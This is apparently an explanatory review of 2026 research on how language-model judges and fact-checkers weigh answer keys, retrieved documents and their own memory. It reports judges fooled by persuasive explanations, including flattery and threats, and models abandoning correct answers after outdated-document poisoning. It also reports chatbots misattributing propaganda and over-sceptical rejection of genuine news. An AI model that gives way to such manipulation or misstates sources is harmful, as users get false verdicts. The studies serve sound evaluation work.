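2. They swapped each reference answer for a wrong one. A same-type swap replaces a person with another person, or a place with another place. A different-type swap might replace a person with a place.
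3. GPT-4o wrote one candidate answer that agreed with the original key and one that agreed with the swapped key.
4. Thirteen judges graded both candidates against both keys, which makes four pairings per question.

One question asks who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup. The original answer key is Gianluigi Buffon, and the swapped key is Joyce John II. The table shows how often two judges gave the right verdict on NaturalQuestions with same-type swaps like this one.

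| Key | Candidate | Right verdict | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Buffon | Correct | 94.5% | 99.7% |
| Buffon | Joyce John II | Incorrect | 98.5% | 97.1% |
| Joyce John II | Buffon | Incorrect | 91.7% | 92.6% |
| Joyce John II | Joyce John II | Correct | 26.8% | 98.7% |

GPT-4o's average accuracy fell from 96.5% with the original keys to 59.3% with the swapped ones, while GPT-5's fell from 98.4% to 95.7%. Nearly all of GPT-4o's loss came from cases where it only had to notice that two names were the same.

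If we count accepting a matching answer as a hit, GPT-4o's discriminability d' dropped from 3.8 to 0.8 and its threshold c rose from 0.3 to 1.0. It seems to have accepted only answers that were true and matched the key, and no answer can do both when the key is false. GPT-5 made a different kind of error. With different-type swaps, where the key to the goalkeeper question might be "Paris", it accepted 95.8% of the answers that matched the key, but it failed to mark 41.5% of the true answers as wrong, even though they didn't match. It often seems to have accepted answers that were either true or a match. That is understandable when the key is impossible, but the task was only to check for a match.

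Larger models did no better. With same-type swaps on NaturalQuestions, the Qwen-2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters lost 24, 30 and 24 points. Reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering, did far better. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost 7 points, compared with 29 for the ordinary version.

Asking an ordinary model to reason doesn't produce this benefit. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step, its losses grew in seven of the eight combinations of question set and swap type. They read 100 cases where this reasoning had turned a right verdict wrong, and in all of them GPT-4o had used its own knowledge to argue against the reference answer. Telling it to rely solely on the reference answer helped more, cutting its loss on NaturalQuestions from 37 points to 23.

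Several results suggest that the judges' memories cause the errors. When the swapped key was a wrong answer the judge had given earlier, the loss in accuracy almost disappeared. When the swapped key was a person, every judge lost more accuracy if that person was famous. A judge remembers enough about Elizabeth II to rule her out as a World Cup goalkeeper, but it may remember nothing about Izumi Iimura. The losses were also smaller for facts that change quickly, so judges sensibly deferred to the key most readily where their memories were most likely to be out of date.

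### Should a judge follow a key it believes is false?

Lee and colleagues think a judge should follow the answer key even when it contradicts what the judge remembers, because a judge's job is to follow the grading instructions. This is reasonable, since the key may be newer than the judge's training data, or the question may be about an imaginary world. If judges replace the key's answers with their own, models graded by different judges are effectively graded against different keys.

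But GPT-4o was right that Buffon won the award. A human examiner who found Joyce John II in the answer key would report the mistake before using the key to mark papers.

Grading instructions often conflate whether an answer matches the reference with whether it is true. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a paper on training models, includes a grading prompt in which the judge must decide whether an answer is "scientifically correct and equivalent to the reference answer". If the reference is wrong, no answer can be both, so a judge that followed this wording exactly would reject every answer, much as GPT-4o did.

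It would be better to ask the judge separately whether the answer matches the key and whether the key itself looks wrong. The first verdict keeps scores comparable, and the second shows people which keys to check. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often keys are wrong.

### Wrong answer keys

Answer keys can be wrong surprisingly often, even when experts write them. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, examined the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, about 29% of those questions had answers that were incorrect or misleading in light of the published literature. The benchmark's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.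 Scale AI, one of the benchmark's makers, later put the error rate at 18%.

The makers looked for questions that leading models got wrong, and this probably contributed because selecting for difficulty also selects for mistakes in the answer key. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them have wrong keys. If models fail 10% of the 950 sound questions and all 50 of the others, the makers keep 145 questions, and more than a third of those have wrong keys.

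In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole benchmark. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. Eight models' accuracy rose by an average of 30 to 40 points on questions where the reviewers had corrected the wording or the answer key. Human experts made the final decisions, but the reviewers used models' answers as part of their evidence, so a few corrections may contain errors that the models share.

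*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) reports an audit that included 98 physics questions from the same benchmark. According to the original grading, GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all 98 on every attempt. Physicists found that the question or key was at fault in 86 cases, the grader in 4 and the model in 8. The 86 include ambiguous questions and missing assumptions as well as wrong keys. Ansari and colleagues warn that training on flawed questions and keys could punish correct reasoning and reinforce mistakes.

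Models have also helped reveal errors in new problems that experts wrote carefully. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark, tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. It compared numerical answers, so no judge's opinion affected the marking. GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have failed several more problems than it had. When the experts rechecked their solutions, they found subtle errors, and in every such case Astra's answer was right. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

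These audits mostly looked for errors where a model disagreed with the key, so they would tend to miss mistakes that the model and the key share. Models can also be wrong to object. In a separate run without web access, Astra rejected two valid physics problems as impossible to solve. An objection from a strong model is therefore a good reason to recheck a key, but not enough to overrule it.

For ordinary factual questions, the main problem is that reference answers are incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports a test in which judges graded 624 answers using only reference answers. They wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references did not cover every correct answer. The paper concludes that a grader can trust a match but needs independent facts when the references are inconclusive. On 26 answers that human annotators had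 found correct although they did not match the references, judges with only the references gave average scores of about 0.3, while judges with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. A match is less reliable on a benchmark like Humanity's Last Exam, where many of the reference answers are false.

### New facts and old memories

Retrieved facts help only if the model uses them. Chatbots sometimes fail to search at all, but even a model that searches can give an outdated answer. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested models in October 2026 on 225 facts, including footballers' clubs, company figures and drug labels. All the facts had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest reported training cutoff among the models.

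One of the models was GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. When asked on 8 August whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, it answered yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Luna had run one search, which returned 18 results, but it opened none and cited an outdated article on PayPal's website.

Luna answered without opening a page 54% of the time when using its own web search. Luna and six configurations of open-weight models then received the same ten search results for each question. Answers were outdated 6.4% of the time when a model opened no page, and 1.3% when it opened and cited one. This comparison doesn't prove that reading caused the difference, because the weakest model also read the least.

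A more direct test used about 50 outdated claims about sport. Gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 of 50 when it had to find the relevant page itself, and none when the researchers put the page in the prompt. The smaller Qwen3-8b endorsed 16 of 49 in the first condition and 8 in the second. Most of Gemma's failures therefore came from not reading the evidence, but Qwen sometimes kept the old answer even when the page was in the prompt.

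Walters and colleagues also examined how models' internal support for each answer changed from layer to layer. In Qwen's failures, the new club ranked above the old one at first, but the old one overtook it in the final layers. Memory alone may not explain this reversal, because the prompt contained a line stating that the player was still at the old club, which gave the old answer support from the text as well.

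With search, every configuration was right on at least 86% of the open questions it answered, and the best was right on 95%.

### Telling a model to check

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to check its evidence. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested this in November 2026 on 3,629 questions about news events, about half from before the models' cutoffs and half from after. For each question, another model wrote a passage supporting the true answer, a similar one supporting a false answer, and a third that left the question open.

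Under the ordinary instruction, the model had to use both the passage and its own knowledge and give the answer it believed. Under the "Verify" instruction, it had to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then answer mainly from the passage or abstain. The table shows how the results for some of the models changed from the ordinary instruction to Verify.

| Events | Model | Gave the false answer after a false passage | Gave the right answer after a true passage |
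|---|---|---|---|
| After cutoff | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.6% → 60.9% | 71.6% → 56.0% |
| After cutoff | Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% → 76.9% | 82.0% → 62.5% |
| After cutoff | o4-mini | 80.5% → 94.2% | 86.2% → 83.7% |
| Before cutoff | GPT-5.1 | 42.7% → 74.8% | 92.3% → 62.5% |
| Before cutoff | o4-mini | 33.9% → 87.0% | 85.8% → 64.2% |

For events after the cutoff, Verify made three of the six models less likely to accept false passages, but those models also gave fewer correct answers. With Verify, of the 247 answers in which Claude stopped repeating the falsehood, 243 became abstentions and only 4 became correct.

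Claude's results under the ordinary instruction help explain this. It accepted the answer in a false passage as often as it gave the right answer after a true one, so its discriminability was roughly zero. Claude had little or no memory of most of these events, and the passages came with no source or second account. A model that has nothing to check a passage against can only raise its threshold for accepting any passage, true or false.

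For events before the cutoff, the Verify instruction increased belief in false passages in all five models tested. The models often knew the right answer, but they were instructed to treat the passage as their main source. Lai and Huang tried to separate the effect of this preference from that of checking, using 902 of the later questions. Telling o4-mini to prefer the passage, without asking it to check, raised its belief in falsehoods from 82% to 97%. Under Verify, which asks for both, the figure was still 96%.

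They then reversed the priority, warning models that the passage might be misleading and telling them to trust their own knowledge. For events before the cutoff, models recovered 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers they had abandoned for a falsehood under Verify. Accuracy with true passages stayed within one point of its level under the ordinary instruction.

The prompt instructs the model to treat a passage as probably wrong if it contradicts what the model learned in training. This works well for old events but would be a poor general rule, because a correct report of PayPal's new chief executive contradicts what an older model learned. FutureBench doesn't test this problem thoroughly. Most of its later questions are about events missing from the models' training data, whereas the PayPal question is about a fact that changed after the model learned it.

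### Absurd evidence and outdated documents

Models can also abandon well-founded knowledge too easily. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions about medical treatments and the clinical trial reports needed to answer them, and replaced the real treatment throughout with an invented word, another medicine, an ordinary object or a poison. The altered reports might describe the benefits of a bowling ball or of mustard gas.

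Nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly drew the same conclusions about the fake treatments as they had about the real ones. Even when told to be sceptical, no model chose the "uncertain" option more than 13 points more often, on average, for the fake treatments than for the real ones. Some models noticed a problem but explained it away. One, given trials of a SIM card, suggested that the term might mean a flat and possibly absorbable material.

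In the models' defence, they were asked what the supplied studies showed, and a summary of absurd studies will be absurd. Mo and colleagues don't claim that models should reject all such evidence. But a doctor who read that SIM cards had cured patients would say that something was wrong with the report, because by Bayes' rule a corrupted document is a far more likely explanation than a treatment that works.

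Trials of poisons are harder to judge, because some poisons are also medicines. Arsenic trioxide is a standard treatment for one form of leukaemia, and nitrogen mustard, a chemical relative of mustard gas, was one of the first chemotherapy drugs. A model that rejected every trial of a poison would reject some surprising but true results. It would do better to warn the reader and look for the original trial.

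Outdated documents are harder to recognise because they are genuine and were once correct. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms where the accepted answer had been reversed. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court overturned the Chevron doctrine, which had required courts to defer to federal agencies on unclear laws. The researchers counted a model as "poisoned" if it answered correctly on its own but incorrectly after reading an outdated document.

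GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document. In another test, Llama abandoned 30% of its correct answers and Qwen 37% when they were not told to trust the document. When they were told to follow it, Llama abandoned 66% and Qwen 75%.

For 50 reversals, the researchers also kept the old document unchanged and varied only the date on which the model was to judge it. The models changed their answers only slightly. When the researchers also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. The models can therefore use an expiry date when given one. Part of their earlier failure is excusable, since a document's date doesn't show whether its advice still applies. The failure is harder to excuse in the poisoning test, where the models had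 just given the current answer without help.

Models reject a false answer key but accept a trial of SIM cards, possibly because a swapped key is only a name, whereas a trial report has methods, numbers and a consistent story. Lai and Huang cite earlier work in which coherent counter-evidence persuaded models. In their own experiment, instructions also mattered. But the studies used different models and tasks, so this explanation remains a guess.

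### Source quality, age and independence

When a document contradicts what a model remembers, the model has to compare the chance that its memory is wrong or out of date with the chance that this source would make this false claim. It can't resolve the conflict by always preferring its memory or always preferring the document.

Suppose a company has a 1% chance of changing its chief executive in any month. Six months after a model's training cutoff, there is about a 6% chance that the chief executive it remembers has left. If a recent company announcement names a successor, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that such an announcement would appear without a real change, the change is about 98% likely. An unsigned web page would leave much more doubt, so the model should keep searching.

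The calculation is different for a fact that cannot change, such as who led the company in 2020. If the model's memory of such facts is wrong once in 1,000 times, even a contradicting source as reliable as the company announcement would make the memory only about as likely to be wrong as right. A memory's age matters only if the fact could have changed since the model learned it.

An old article that agrees with a model's memory adds little independent evidence, because the training data may have included that article or others like it. Luna's PayPal article and its memory both described the company before March, so their agreement was almost no evidence about the company in August. Several models that reject the same answer key may have learned the same misconception, so an expert's fresh calculation is better evidence than another model's rejection.

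System designers can make these judgments easier by giving the model each document's source, date and, where known, the date it stopped applying. Ahmed and colleagues tested a search ranking that favoured recent documents and looked for signs that newer guidance had replaced older guidance. It reduced poisoning by a modest 4.6 to 10 points when the dates were accurate. Recency is a crude guide, however, because a newer document can be less reliable than an older one, such as a recent rumour compared with last year's court ruling.

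Checking the page a model cites may catch more errors. Walters and colleagues asked models for a source, and in 27 of the 33 cases where the answer was outdated, the cited page contradicted it.

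## Scepticism towards true news and unexpected science

Whether an AI fact-checker or reviewer tends to reject what it judges depends on the model and the material. Some models call much real celebrity news fake, while others rarely do. Chatbots reject most foreign propaganda but accept many forged pictures, and AI judges can overrate research questions that only look original.

### Genuine entertainment news

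Celebrity news outlets are sometimes the first to report a true story, despite their poor reputation. In 2009 the website TMZ reported Michael Jackson's death nearly an hour before the television networks confirmed it.

Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, asked four models whether news stories were real or fake. The main test used 1,800 stories, all genuine and from the same collection. Of these, 1,421 were about celebrities and their private lives, and 379 were "hard news" about matters such as crime and official decisions. The models saw only the text and could not search the web.

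DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled 17.5% of the genuine entertainment stories fake, compared with 7.4% of the genuine hard news. The figures for GPT-5.2 were 20.9% and 12.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely labelled a genuine story fake, and the kind of story made no clear difference. The stories are several years old, so these two models may have memorised more of them.

DeepSeek was a lenient judge of entertainment news, even though its errors look like over-scepticism. Lai also gave it 347 fake entertainment stories, and it accepted 49% of them. If calling a story real counts as acceptance, its discriminability d' was only about 1.0 and its threshold c was a lenient −0.5 or so. It rejected true stories mainly because it was bad at telling them from false ones. Lai doesn't report how the models handled fake hard news, so we can't tell whether they were stricter with entertainment or worse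 at judging it. Some extra strictness would be reasonable if celebrity stories are false more often than hard news.

Lai tested whether the gossipy style was to blame by having DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the entertainment stories as hard news and giving the models both versions. GPT-5.2 called 22% of the originals fake and 32% of the rewritten versions. DeepSeek called 10% fake both times, because the rewriting corrected three of its misjudgements and introduced three new ones. The sober style didn't help either model, but style may still matter. The rewriting also cut the average length from 231 words to 139 and removed about half of the names, and having fewer details to judge by may have hidden the effect of style.

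Changing the prompt helped one model. When Lai prompted DeepSeek to act as an expert fact-checker of entertainment news, it accepted 77 of 155 genuine stories that it had called fake under the ordinary prompt. It also caught about as many fake stories as before (54% against 51%). Some of the gain may be noise, because DeepSeek's verdicts varied even when the prompt stayed the same. When Lai repeated the ordinary prompt on 249 genuine stories that DeepSeek had called fake, its verdict changed on 94. In a small trial with GPT-5.2, the expert prompt corrected only 3 of 33 errors and introduced 7 new ones.

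Lai then read the models' explanations for 85 wrong verdicts. In 41%, the model treated claims about private life as impossible to verify, and in 32% it distrusted entertainment journalism in general (in a few, it did both). A model that can't verify a story from its text should say so, but the prompt allowed only a verdict of "real" or "fake" and a credibility score.

Guo and colleagues found more direct evidence that suspicion of a style can make a model doubt true claims. In their experiment on claims about events after the training cutoff, they also briefed models on persuasion tactics common in misinformation, such as appeals to fear. Among claims for which Gemini 2.5 Flash had reported no factual basis, the briefing lowered its average rating of true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 out of 7, but didn't lower its ratings of false ones. When they added a reminder that persuasion is not proof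 of falsehood, the gap between its ratings of true and false claims rose to 1.96 points, from 0.88 with no briefing. GPT-4o-mini improved even without the reminder.

### Doubt among people and fact-checkers

People also doubt true news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined the results of 67 articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of news. On average, people rated true news 1.12 standard deviations more accurate than false news, a large difference. But they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by a smaller margin of 0.32 standard deviations. They were sceptical of news that clashed with their own side's political views, but showed no clear bias either way on news that agreed with those views.

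The false items were all ones that fact-checkers had debunked. These may be easier to spot than other falsehoods, which would exaggerate the difference.

Professional fact-checkers do little to correct mistaken doubt, because they rarely publish a verdict of "true". Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, examined about 116,000 verdicts from 39 organisations and found that only 8% were "true". Among American fact-checkers, PolitiFact rates 11% of claims true or mostly true, and Snopes rates 29% that way.

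The claims that ordinary people question are different. On the social network X, users can reply to a post by asking the chatbot Grok whether it is true. Wack and Warren collected such requests from January and February 2026. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok called either true or false, it called 51.4% true. Grok makes mistakes, but when the researchers checked a sample with Perplexity, Perplexity agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones.

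X also lets volunteers write Community Notes, which can appear under a post to correct it. X has a rule against showing notes that confirm a post is accurate, but volunteers still wrote 2,981 of them on the questioned posts.

A low share of true ratings doesn't necessarily mean fact-checkers are biased, because they choose claims that look suspicious. Wisconsin Watch, which answers questions from readers, rated 74% of the claims it checked as true. This selection matters if an AI judge uses fact-checks to learn how often questioned claims are true. Suppose a judge with a d' of 2 uses the best threshold for a mix in which 8% of claims are true. If half of the posts that X users ask about are true, the judge would accept only about 41% of the true ones. With a threshold suited to those posts, it would accept about 84%.

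### Propaganda and forged pictures

Scepticism is often right, because some governments and their supporters deliberately spread many false stories online. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment by NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. In July, they asked six chatbots with web access two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. One question was neutral and the other assumed that the story was true.

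On average, the chatbots tested debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, for example, every chatbot pointed out the mistake. The chatbots failed to challenge a false story less often than ordinary search results did, but the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often.

NPR counted muddled answers as failures. Meta AI, for instance, repeated a false story about wounded Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and attributed it to a magazine that had never published it. It did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

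A chatbot that denied everything would have got full marks, because all 15 stories were false. The test therefore shows that chatbots can resist propaganda, but not that they would accept an equally startling true story. A chatbot that fails to debunk a story also doesn't always believe it. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer.

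Full Fact's findings, also from August, were less favourable, since the chatbots accepted many falsehoods. Two differences between the tests probably explain much of this. Most of the errors Full Fact found concerned pictures or videos, which a chatbot can't check just by finding an article on the same subject. Full Fact also asked its questions just before publishing its own article, when there may have been little reliable coverage to find. After publication, every model that had accepted the fake picture of a Ryanair window corrected itself, which suggests that these chatbots rely heavily on checking that others have already done.

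Even in Full Fact's trial, some models were too sceptical. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and did so again after Full Fact had published its article.

### Papers that surprise a language model

In science, a reviewer who rejects whatever seems unlikely will avoid many errors but may also miss the most important results. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, examined what happens to papers that surprise a language model. They measured surprise by perplexity, which is based on the probability that the model gives to each word of a paper's abstract:

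perplexity = exp[−(1/n) × Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)]

A perplexity of 9 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing among nine equally likely ones. Zhang and Evans calculated perplexity for more than two million papers with five open models, testing each model only on papers published after its training cutoff. The table gives some averages for one of them, Llama-3-8B.

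| Papers | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| Named as surprising by a panel of scientists | 13.20 |
| Cited in *Nature*'s list of ten people who shaped science in 2024 | 12.25 |
| Retracted research articles | 12.09 |
| *Physics World*'s ten breakthroughs of 2024 | 11.02 |
| All original research articles | 9.15 |
| Named as unsurprising by the panel | 9.14 |

Breakthroughs and retracted papers had similarly high perplexity, meaning that the model predicted them poorly. In the natural and social sciences, high-perplexity papers were over-represented in both the most and the least prestigious 5% of journals. In the arts and humanities, they were rarer in the top journals and more common in the bottom ones.

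Human reviewers were also less sure about surprising papers. Among about 8,000 conference papers, those with higher perplexity tended to receive more varied ratings and less confident reviews. The average rating of these papers was very slightly higher, so these reviewers did not generally reject surprising work.

Perplexity measures how typical a text is, so a paper's wording can raise it. Zhang and Evans found that replacing words with synonyms changed it by less than half a standard deviation, which suggests that phrasing isn't the main cause. An uncommon subject or specialised vocabulary could still raise it. Prestige and retraction are also imperfect guides to truth, since good journals publish errors. The results show that an AI reviewer should not reject or admire a paper because its text is improbable, but they don't show that AI reviewers do this, since a reviewer that reasons about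 a paper can set aside how improbable its words are.

### The refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis

A result in computer science shows how far well-founded expectations can mislead a reviewer. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps for n points. Decades of work had produced only speedups too small to lower either exponent, so researchers adopted the hypotheses that nobody could lower them.

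In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the 3SUM and APSP conjectures, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995 respectively. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

A reviewer who relied on expert expectation would have had three respectable reasons to reject this paper:

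- **Many related problems had resisted improvement.** Researchers had shown that a fast method for certain other problems would also give a fast method for 3SUM or shortest paths. They took this as evidence that those problems were hard too. But such a link, called a reduction, works just as well if one of the other problems turns out to be easy. The linked problems were never independent evidence, and one new algorithm sped up many of them at once.
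- **Mathematicians had proved that some kinds of program can't do better.** These proofs cover only programs limited to certain operations, and the new algorithm is not limited in that way.
- **Experts had tried similar ideas and failed.** Alman and Vassilevska Williams were among them. The new algorithm takes a 1982 method for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) and leaves out the work needed only for unwanted entries in the result. They had tried this with other multiplication methods, without success. The 1982 method happens to have a structure that makes it work.

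These reasons justified a low prior, but they don't show whether the proof contains a mistake. Running the program would not have helped much either. For a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves only about 1% of the steps, and constant factors, which the theory leaves out, could easily outweigh that saving.

Checking the proof does help. Claude verified the main results in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules, so how plausible a theorem seems has no effect on the result. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the paper, but this is much less work than checking every step.

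Suppose only 1 in 100 papers claiming such a breakthrough is right. If a careful human reader approves 95% of correct proofs and 10% of faulty ones, approval raises the probability that the proof is correct to just 9%, so continued doubt would be reasonable. If a computer check approves every correct proof and only 1 in 100,000 faulty ones, approval raises that probability to 99.9%. A reviewer who still hesitated because the result was unexpected would be counting the low prior twice.

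In November, other researchers gave a different algorithm for 3SUM that also takes fewer than n² steps, in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026). They extended the approach to sums of five, seven or any larger odd number of terms, for which a similar hypothesis had been proposed.

### AI judges and the look of novelty

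Telling AI reviewers to reward novelty may not make them less dismissive, because they are not very good at recognising it. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, used AI to reconstruct the research questions behind 746 recent computer science papers. They then gave models the earlier papers that this work had built on and asked them to propose five questions of their own.

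For 50 cases, two human experts and two AI judges compared GPT-5.5's questions with the real one and decided which was less obvious. The experts did not know the source of each question.

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the real paper's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

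The experts found many of the model's questions narrow and too closely tied to the earlier papers. Sinhahajari and colleagues suggest that the AI judges rewarded the questions for sounding as if they filled a gap in the literature.

The scoring method may exaggerate the disagreement. In the benchmark's main comparisons, GPT-5.5 wins if a judge scores any of its five questions above the real one. If all six questions were equally good and there were no ties, this would happen 83% of the time by chance. The two experts also agreed in only 60% of cases. Still, both preferred the real questions, so the study gives good reason to distrust AI scores for novelty.

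Even a perfect judge of novelty could not tell surprising truths from surprising errors by novelty alone. A faulty refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis would have looked just as novel as the correct one. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI review systems accepted up to 82% of the fabricated papers that AI agents had written without running any real experiments.

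Liu and colleagues also cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which human reviewers were more likely to select proposals that people rated as novel, but GPT-4o was not. So an AI reviewer can overrate fabricated work but give no credit for real originality. Human reviewers are an unreliable standard too, since in another experiment that Liu and colleagues cite, evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals.

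## Plausible explanations that lead judges to accept wrong answers

No answer key exists for a new research paper, and many AI judges work without one on ordinary questions too. A judge without a key has to work out the right answer itself, and if it can't, it has little to go on except how the submitted answer reads.

### Judging without a reference answer

Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages. They first examined each judge's knowledge of the task, then varied whether and where the prompt included a reference answer. Without a reference, the judges tended to accept wrong answers. Adding one reversed as many as 85% of their verdicts in some settings, and where people had also marked the answers, the changed verdicts generally matched the human ones. Although 85% is an extreme, it shows that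 verdicts made without a reference can be very unreliable.

Judges that score responses give high scores for a similar reason. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that 12 judges, including three trained specifically for judging, gave scores clustered near the top of the scale because most responses seem strong when seen alone.

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, measured the effect on questions whose right answers were beyond dispute. They wrote 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a group of devices, and calculated the answers from 45,441 device records. Six systems built on Qwen3-14B gave 4,530 answers, and only 20.4% were right. The table shows the results for two of the judges.

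| Judge | Shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Answer key | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Question only | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer key | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 25.6% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Question only | 58.0% | 22.4% |

Judges without an answer key can be strict as well as lenient. Opus accepted only about one in nine of the wrong answers and rejected nearly a third of the right ones, while Qwen3-8B accepted more than half of the wrong ones. With only the question to judge by, Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3-14B both ranked the worst system first, though it looked nothing up and was right 4.2% of the time. Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of that system's errors. A likely reason is that the errors came from a Qwen model's memory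 and so resembled what the Qwen judges had learned.

Opus accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from the system that queried the database of devices, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that only retrieved text. A figure calculated from a database looks authoritative even if the query was for the wrong thing.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a judge's balanced accuracy was 92% with a reference answer, 85% with relevant background knowledge and 65% with neither, but concludes that a reference does harm when it is only one of many acceptable answers. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found the same limit. A reference raised the small judge Kev-4B to 88% accuracy on questions with one right answer, within seven points of Claude Opus. On a test of following precise instructions, where many answers are acceptable, the same judge scored 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist.

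### Changing only the explanation

Most answers come with an explanation, which gives a judge without a reference answer more text to consider. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, published in October 2026, tests how these explanations affect judge models that can read images. Its benchmark, JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation), changes only the explanation and keeps the image, question and answer fixed.

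The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that lead models to describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly. Fourteen judges saw each image, question and answer, without a reference answer, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". Either of the two "incorrect" verdicts counts as a rejection.

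GPT-5.4 mini also wrote the explanations. For a plain justification, the researchers gave it the answer and asked why this was the answer. For a chain of reasoning, they used what it had written while producing the answer. For deliberate persuasion, they had it rewrite that reasoning using one of 41 techniques, such as flattery, threats or expert endorsement. The two controls were an empty explanation (stock text about examining the image carefully) and a mismatched one (reasoning about a different question from the same field).

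| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Empty | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% |

The judges accepted more than half of the wrong answers even without an explanation. The questions were hard for them, and on average they answered only 52% correctly themselves.

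A plain justification led the average judge to accept about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers and 9 more of the 84 right ones. This added about three errors overall, so average accuracy fell only from 58.3% to 56.6%. Gemma 3-27B became more accurate with explanations, though its rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 8 to 10 percentage points.

This near-cancellation depends on the share of answers that are wrong. At the same rates, if 90% of the answers were wrong, a plain justification would cut accuracy from 46% to 35%. If only 10% were wrong, it would raise accuracy from 73% to 82%. The explanations would lower accuracy most on hard questions, where most answers are wrong and people most need a judge.

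In signal detection terms, the judges' threshold for accepting an answer (c) fell by 0.39 to 0.45 on average. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d') rose by 0.04 to 0.09, which is too little to distinguish from no change. The researchers call this "plausibility capture", meaning that a coherent text supporting an answer makes judges more willing to accept it. The evidence that the threshold fell is stronger than the evidence that d' stayed the same, because the margins of error allow a rise in d' of up to 0.3 for some kinds of explanation.

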